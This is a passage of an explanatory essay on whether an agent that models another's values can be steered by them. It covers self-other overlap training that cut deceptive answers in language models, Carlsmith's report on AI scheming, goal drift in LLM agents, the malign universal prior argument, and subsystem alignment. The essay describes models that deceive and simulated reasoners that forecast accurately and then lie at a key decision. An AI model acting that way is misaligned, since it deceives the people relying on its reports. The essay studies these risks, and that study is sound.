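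These neurons mostly fed a second-layer neuron that strongly favoured leaping forward, which takes Frog away from rough ground rather than helping Toad. Two other pathways led to helping. One relied on neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress, and the other combined both kinds of neuron. Wyrick regards the combined pathway as a functional analogue of empathy. But the first pathway shows that the same neurons can represent both an agent's own distress and another's, yet drive behaviour that protects only the agent itself.

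The index also changed during training, rising sharply when the network first became reasonably competent and then declining steadily as its predictions kept improving. Byrnes expects spillover to follow roughly this course, although he expects the shared meaning to last.

However, it is only weak evidence for either side. The networks had no reward and no learned evaluator. They copied labels that marked helping as the correct action whenever it was best for Frog. The game also used the same symbol, a 9, for distress in either character, so a neuron that only detected a 9 would have looked like a mirror neuron. Wyrick reports seeing similar patterns in transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, but gives no details.

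### Training the overlap in

If a competent learner tends to remove spillover, designers might add a mechanism that keeps it. Marc Carauleanu, who Byrnes says has made claims similar to Millidge's, developed a training method that could do this. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu and colleagues fine-tuned language models so that the models' internal activations were more alike for matched sentences about themselves and about others.

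They then tested the models on scenarios in which a model could mislead someone, such as a burglar asking which room holds the valuable item. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6 per cent to 17.2 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 100 per cent to 9.3 and 2.7 per cent in two larger models. They reported little or no loss of general ability.

These effects are large, but they were found on a narrow set of scenarios and in models that are now old. The results are also about honesty, and a model that tells a burglar where the valuables are doesn't necessarily want the burglar to have them. It may just be answering as if it had asked the question itself. If the overlap went far enough to confuse the model about who wants what, the model would become worse at predicting people, so the training has to preserve some of the difference between the model and others.

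### Is there a goal slot?

All of this assumes that a trained agent has an evaluator that we can distinguish from the rest of it. Joe Carlsmith questions this in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. People often imagine that an AI has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", with the engine made up of its world model, planning and other abilities. Training could then change what is in the slot without changing the engine. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness, and A, with its file, is about as clean as an agent can be.

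A messy agent's behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, each active in certain situations. Carlsmith says the distinction isn't fully clear to him, but he thinks it is a matter of degree, with humans somewhere in the middle. They can plan for almost any task described to them, but they also give in to temptation. Explicit planning helps an agent that has to cope with many different environments, while an agent that has to act quickly in a familiar one, such as a bond trader, may do better with good habits.

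In a messy agent, values and abilities can be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two people applying to work on a factory farm. One is an animal rights advocate who plans to donate the wages, and the other loves doing the work efficiently. Even if both are equally strong and clever, the advocate will probably do the job worse, because compassion affects how the advocate handles the animals and what the advocate notices.

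Premise 1 fails for such an agent, since it has no U for its choices to depend on. If A were messy, practice at predicting B might change habits of attention that also guide A's own actions. After years of spotting rare stamps on B's behalf, A might start stopping at every stamp stall. But a little practice at modelling B would be unlikely to make B's values take over, because, as Carlsmith points out, redirecting a messy system might require changing many of its habits at once.

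Some language-model agents have something like a goal slot, because their users write the goal in the instructions at the start. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents such a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives in their environment. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (units of text, each about a word or less) in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text as it got longer. So an agent's behaviour can move away from its written goal even when the wording of that goal hasn't changed. These models are now about two years old, and the experiment didn't test whether representing somebody else's values causes drift.

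### Goals made of the same stuff as beliefs

Richard Ngo would give up the utility function altogether. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposes that an intelligent agent's goal is the same type of thing as its world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea inchoate, partly because he isn't sure what a world model is.

He describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function gives a number to every possible world, usually based on simple features, such as how many paperclips there are. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how much worse another cathedral would be, or how much more likely it would have to be for them to choose it instead. They work by moving towards the ideal, as a guided rocket corrects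 its course without calculating how bad each size of miss would be.

The test for adoption is hard to apply to an agent like the cathedral builder, because they may have no ranking of outcomes and gambles to compare. We could still ask whether their picture of the ideal cathedral has become more like someone else's.

Ngo's view also removes a protection in A's original design, where a fact about B could not become part of a function that counted clips. If A's goal is a model of a desirable world, and A also models the world B desires, the two models are the same type of thing, so A needs a marker for which one it is trying to bring about. Nothing in Ngo's proposal implies that A would lose this marker, but the marker, rather than a difference in type, would keep A's goal separate from its model of B's.

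One reader of Ngo's post gives the decision transformer as a simple example. This network is trained to predict what happens in recordings of agents at work, such as people playing video games. To make it play, someone tells it that the player eventually wins, has it predict the player's next move, and uses that prediction as its move. It has no utility function or reward function, and its beliefs never change, yet it plays fairly well. If the recordings included both paperclip makers and stamp collectors, changing the stated result from "many clips" to "many stamps" would make it pursue stamps.

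A language model playing a character is in a partly similar position. If someone asks it to write as B, its prediction of what B would write becomes its output. Ordinary use doesn't change the network's weights, so B's tastes affect the output only while the role is in the text the model is processing, and even then they may compete with dispositions from earlier training. If developers later train the model on what it wrote as B, the weights change, and some of B's tastes could then appear in conversations where nobody has mentioned B.

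## Modelled agents that influence the agent's predictions

A language model writing as B outputs its prediction of B, whereas A uses such a prediction only as information. But A relies on P for all its forecasts, so if B's reasoning could shape them, A might work for B even though U still counted clips and "clip" kept its meaning. Premise 3, that B's values appear in P only as facts about B, may not hold for a very detailed model.

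### A model that runs

A description of B is a set of facts that A looks up when needed, such as "B will trade wire for stamps", whereas a detailed simulation of B is a running process that makes its own choices. A good enough simulation will reach whatever conclusions B would, including some that A hasn't thought of. For example, it might conclude that it is running inside A and that its next choice will affect A's plans.

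This does little harm if A uses an exact simulation only to predict B. The real B would have the same evidence and make the same choice for the same reasons, so the forecast would be right. It becomes a problem if the simulated B can tell that it is simulated, or if A relies on it for forecasts about other things. Suppose B understands wire better than A does, and A has learned to trust the simulated B's opinion on whether a batch will snap. A then has an adviser with its own interests, which could be right about wire for years and then give a false answer when that would get B more stamps. A could get this bad advice even though, as Yudkowsky says, a computer can model B without sharing B's feelings.

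### Ten clips or eight

Suppose A is choosing between making clips and serving B, and has two hypotheses about what will happen. Under the ordinary hypothesis, making clips yields 10 clips. Under the other, which B's reasoning has shaped, it yields none because the wire will snap. Serving B yields 8 clips under both. If *q* is the posterior probability of the hypothesis that B has shaped (its probability given all of A's evidence), then

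EU(make clips) = 10(1 − q) + 0q = 10(1 − q)

EU(serve B) = 8(1 − q) + 8q = 8

The two are equal when *q* is 0.2, and above that A serves B, even if it thinks the hypothesis is probably false. When *q* is 0.25, for example, making clips is worth only 7.5, which is less than serving B is worth. If serving B yielded 9.9 clips, A would serve B at any probability above 0.01.

A has not adopted B's values, because it still ranks ten clips above eight and eight above none, however many stamps come with them. Goal-content integrity gives A no reason to object, since nobody has proposed changing U. The case resembles a threat, but the real B may not have threatened anything and may not know that A exists.

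A could reach the threshold by reasoning correctly. For example, if the hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and then correctly predicts eight coin tosses that the ordinary hypothesis treats as random, its odds rise by a factor of 2⁸, or 256, and its probability rises to about 0.204. Accurate predictions are normally good evidence that the next one will be accurate too, but they are worse evidence if their source cares what A does with the next one.

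If A will face the same choice tomorrow, it can protect itself by experimenting. When *q* is 0.25, A can expect 7.5 clips from making clips today, but it will then know which hypothesis is true and can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5 tomorrow. That totals 17 clips, compared with 16 from serving B on both days. Serving B would teach A nothing, because both hypotheses predict 8 clips. The danger is therefore greatest when A decides only once, or when it couldn't recover from a failed experiment.

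### Reasoners inside simple hypotheses

So far, B's reasoning has entered P because A set out to model B. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argued in a 2016 blog post that reasoners might also turn up in a predictor that nobody built to model them. His argument is about the universal prior, an idealised way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses before seeing any evidence, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The hypotheses are, roughly, all the computer programs that make predictions. In the notation of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the probability of a string of observations *x* is

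ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ σᵢ(x)

where σᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis *i* gives to *x*, and wᵢ is the weight of that hypothesis. The weight is 2 to the power −K(i), where K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies *i*, so each extra bit halves it. If the observations come from any process that a computer could simulate, a predictor that uses this prior will make accurate predictions once it has seen enough of them.

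Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates Christiano's argument, which has four premises:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which reasoners evolve.
2. Some of these reasoners care what the predictor's user does.
3. They can predict the user's observations as well as rival programs of similar length.
4. They can keep predicting well until a decision that matters to them, and then make a false prediction.

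If all four are true, part of the user's forecast at that moment depends on what the reasoners want.

The first premise relies on the universal prior penalising long programs but not slow ones. A short program with a few simple laws can produce a rich universe if it runs for long enough. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading off the output, though the real figure might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Xu suggests that the reasoners might want resources in other universes and could get them by influencing decisions there.

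The reasoners might be able to compete with an honest hypothesis, though this is less obvious. An honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one camera on one planet as the source of the observations, which takes a lot of bits. The reasoners can ignore almost all possible camera locations, because they care only about users who are making important decisions with a version of the prior that favours the reasoners' own universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on these cases would multiply the reasoners' weight by between 10⁹ and 10¹², which is worth 30 to 40 bits.

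Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches. The program specifies only a universe, and the reasoners in it decide when to stop being accurate, so the switch needs no code of its own.

### Could the reasoners do it?

Reasoners inside a program may not know how to affect its output. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* imagines them living on the "work tapes" of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, which writes its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing they observe depends on the output tape. If the machine has 80 output instructions and each could be one of three kinds, the reasoners face 3⁸⁰ possibilities and have no evidence about which is correct. The response concludes that intelligence and effort wouldn't help them.

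Christiano replies that the honest hypothesis has a similar problem, because very few ways of reading an output from a universe would pick out one particular camera. The reasoners don't need to know which way is correct, since they can prepare for many at once, and he thinks far more ways would pick out their output than the camera's. This is the right comparison, but both numbers are guesses. One reviewer of Xu's post complains that both sides argue verbally about questions of counting, such as how many programs of a given length produce universes containing reasoners.

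The computation required is another obstacle. To influence a user, the reasoners would have to work out what the user will observe, perhaps by simulating the user's whole universe, and they could use the same computing power for things they value directly. Xu answers that the amount of computation required is largely fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so reasoners inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but that approximation would favour programs that answer quickly and give very little weight to one that runs through the history of a universe before each answer. The reasoners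 could therefore influence only a predictor that uses the exact prior, which they can't study.

One reader replied that the reasoners need only a rough understanding of the user. For example, an expert competing with nine others for a government's trust can guess how the government will choose between them without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist answered that rough models containing still rougher models might behave quite differently from the ideal case. Another participant asked for a formal model of the situation, and without one it is hard to say who is right.

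### Competition among reasoners

Reasoners in different universes would presumably want different things, so their influence might cancel out. In the small example, suppose the hypothesis that B has shaped has a probability of 0.3. A serves B, because serving B is worth 8 and making clips is worth only 7. Suppose a rival, D, has also shaped a hypothesis with a probability of 0.3, under which making clips yields 10 and serving B yields nothing. Making clips is still worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, but serving B is now worth only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so A goes back to making clips.

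This works because B and D have equal weight. If D's hypothesis takes five more bits to specify, it has 1/32 of the weight of B's, or a probability of about 0.01. Serving B is then worth about 7.9, so A serves B. Xu suggests that, for the same reason, one simple universe might have most of the influence over a given version of the prior. Xu also suggests that very few universes might both have enough influence and contain agents that care about a particular decision. Even if 100 universes had equal influence, the agents in each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and leave the other occasions to the rest.

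The reasoners may also have a reason not to deceive anyone. If they make decisions in the same way as the people they might deceive, choosing to deceive would in effect mean choosing a world in which others deceive them. So nostalgebraist suggests that they would all do better not to interfere with one another's predictions. This requires them to be alike and to recognise it, and it gives no reason for restraint to reasoners who never use such a predictor themselves, since they would have nothing to lose.

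### Does enough data solve the problem?

Wentworth, in a review of Xu's post, points out that with enough data the universal prior predicts as well as any computable predictor. Reasoners who make false predictions lose weight, so they can't have a lasting influence. However, the guarantee limits the total size of the errors, not when they happen. Suppose the reasoners' hypothesis is 20 bits ahead of the honest one, which means it has about a million times the weight. It could then wrongly give odds of a million to one against something the honest hypothesis was sure of, and only then would the two be level. That one error might be enough to spoil a very important decision.

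The guarantee also assumes that the predicted world is computable. Wentworth notes that this assumption fails if events depend on the predictor's output, because the predictor is not computable. A acts on its predictions, so events in its world do depend on them. Wentworth expects the problem to disappear once researchers have a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict. Another commenter replied that reasoners could still do harm by waiting for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback, but thought this unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

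### Would a practical learner be vulnerable?

Defenders of the universal prior say that its different versions converge with enough data and that computable approximations to it exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) points out that the approximations don't always converge, so a user can't rely on both points at once. If A used an approximation, it might lose the guarantee that limits the reasoners' influence, but the argument that they have influence might not apply either, because it was about the ideal prior.

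One modification, the speed prior, penalises programs for running time as well as length, so universes that take a long time to produce reasoners would lose much of their weight. Xu cites Evan Hubinger's reply that a fast program can find and run slower programs, and the problem might reappear in those.

Kosoy, also reviewing Xu's post, thinks the details of Solomonoff's prior matter less than three features that a powerful AI might share: a preference for simple explanations, the ability to reason about which kinds of universe contain simulators, and hypotheses about its own observations, as if it stood outside the world. An agent with the third feature has to explain why it sees through one particular set of sensors. "Someone is simulating the agent that has these sensors" may be a shorter explanation than any that starts from physics. Kosoy proposes that the agent's hypotheses instead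 describe the world without giving the agent a special place in it. She claims this would remove the harmful hypotheses' enormous advantage over the true one, but not that it would remove every harmful hypothesis.

Cole Wyeth, earlier a sceptic, partly changed his mind because of a similar consideration, which he describes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). A predictor that uses the universal prior assigns a low probability to running on a computer, and so to finding itself inside a robot. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision makers can explain why it is in one, with little added complexity. But Wyeth lists many conditions that the simulators' universe would have to meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about other universes.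 Even then, the simulator hypothesis would lose probability each time an important moment passed without interference, though this might take years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". His post is still the latest in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list that Demski last edited in February 2026.

Reasoners in distant universes are probably a minor worry for any system that people could build. But B's influence in the small example requires only that A contain a capable model of someone with goals and trust that model on a matter A can't check.

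### Parts that work at cross purposes

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem subsystem alignment. An agent embedded in the world is made of parts, and if some of these pursue their own goals, the agent can have adversaries inside it as well as outside. In their example, one subsystem has the goal of accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first than to do well. They admit that treating the two subsystems as separate agents isn't very realistic, but they expect conflicts between parts to be hard to avoid, especially when nobody built the parts on purpose.

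Their example concerns a goal-directed part that corrupts the beliefs it depends on. In A, that part is the simulated B inside P. U can't prevent the corruption, because it only assigns numbers to outcomes and doesn't check whether B has distorted their probabilities. A also can't simply decide to ignore forecasts that B has influenced. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post observes that a harmful hypothesis doesn't seem harmful to the agent that holds it. It is just a belief about the world, and the agent would need some other belief to become suspicious of it.

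Demski and Garrabrant recommend designs that don't depend on getting the relative power of their parts exactly right. If the rest of A understands wire as well as the simulated B does, A can notice when the simulated B's forecasts about wire are wrong. A may miss these errors if the simulated B is far more capable than the rest of A. A could avoid this problem by replacing the simulation with a description of B, but it would then predict B less accurately in situations the description doesn't cover. A could also keep the simulation but use it only to predict B's choices, since it can later compare those predictions with what B does.
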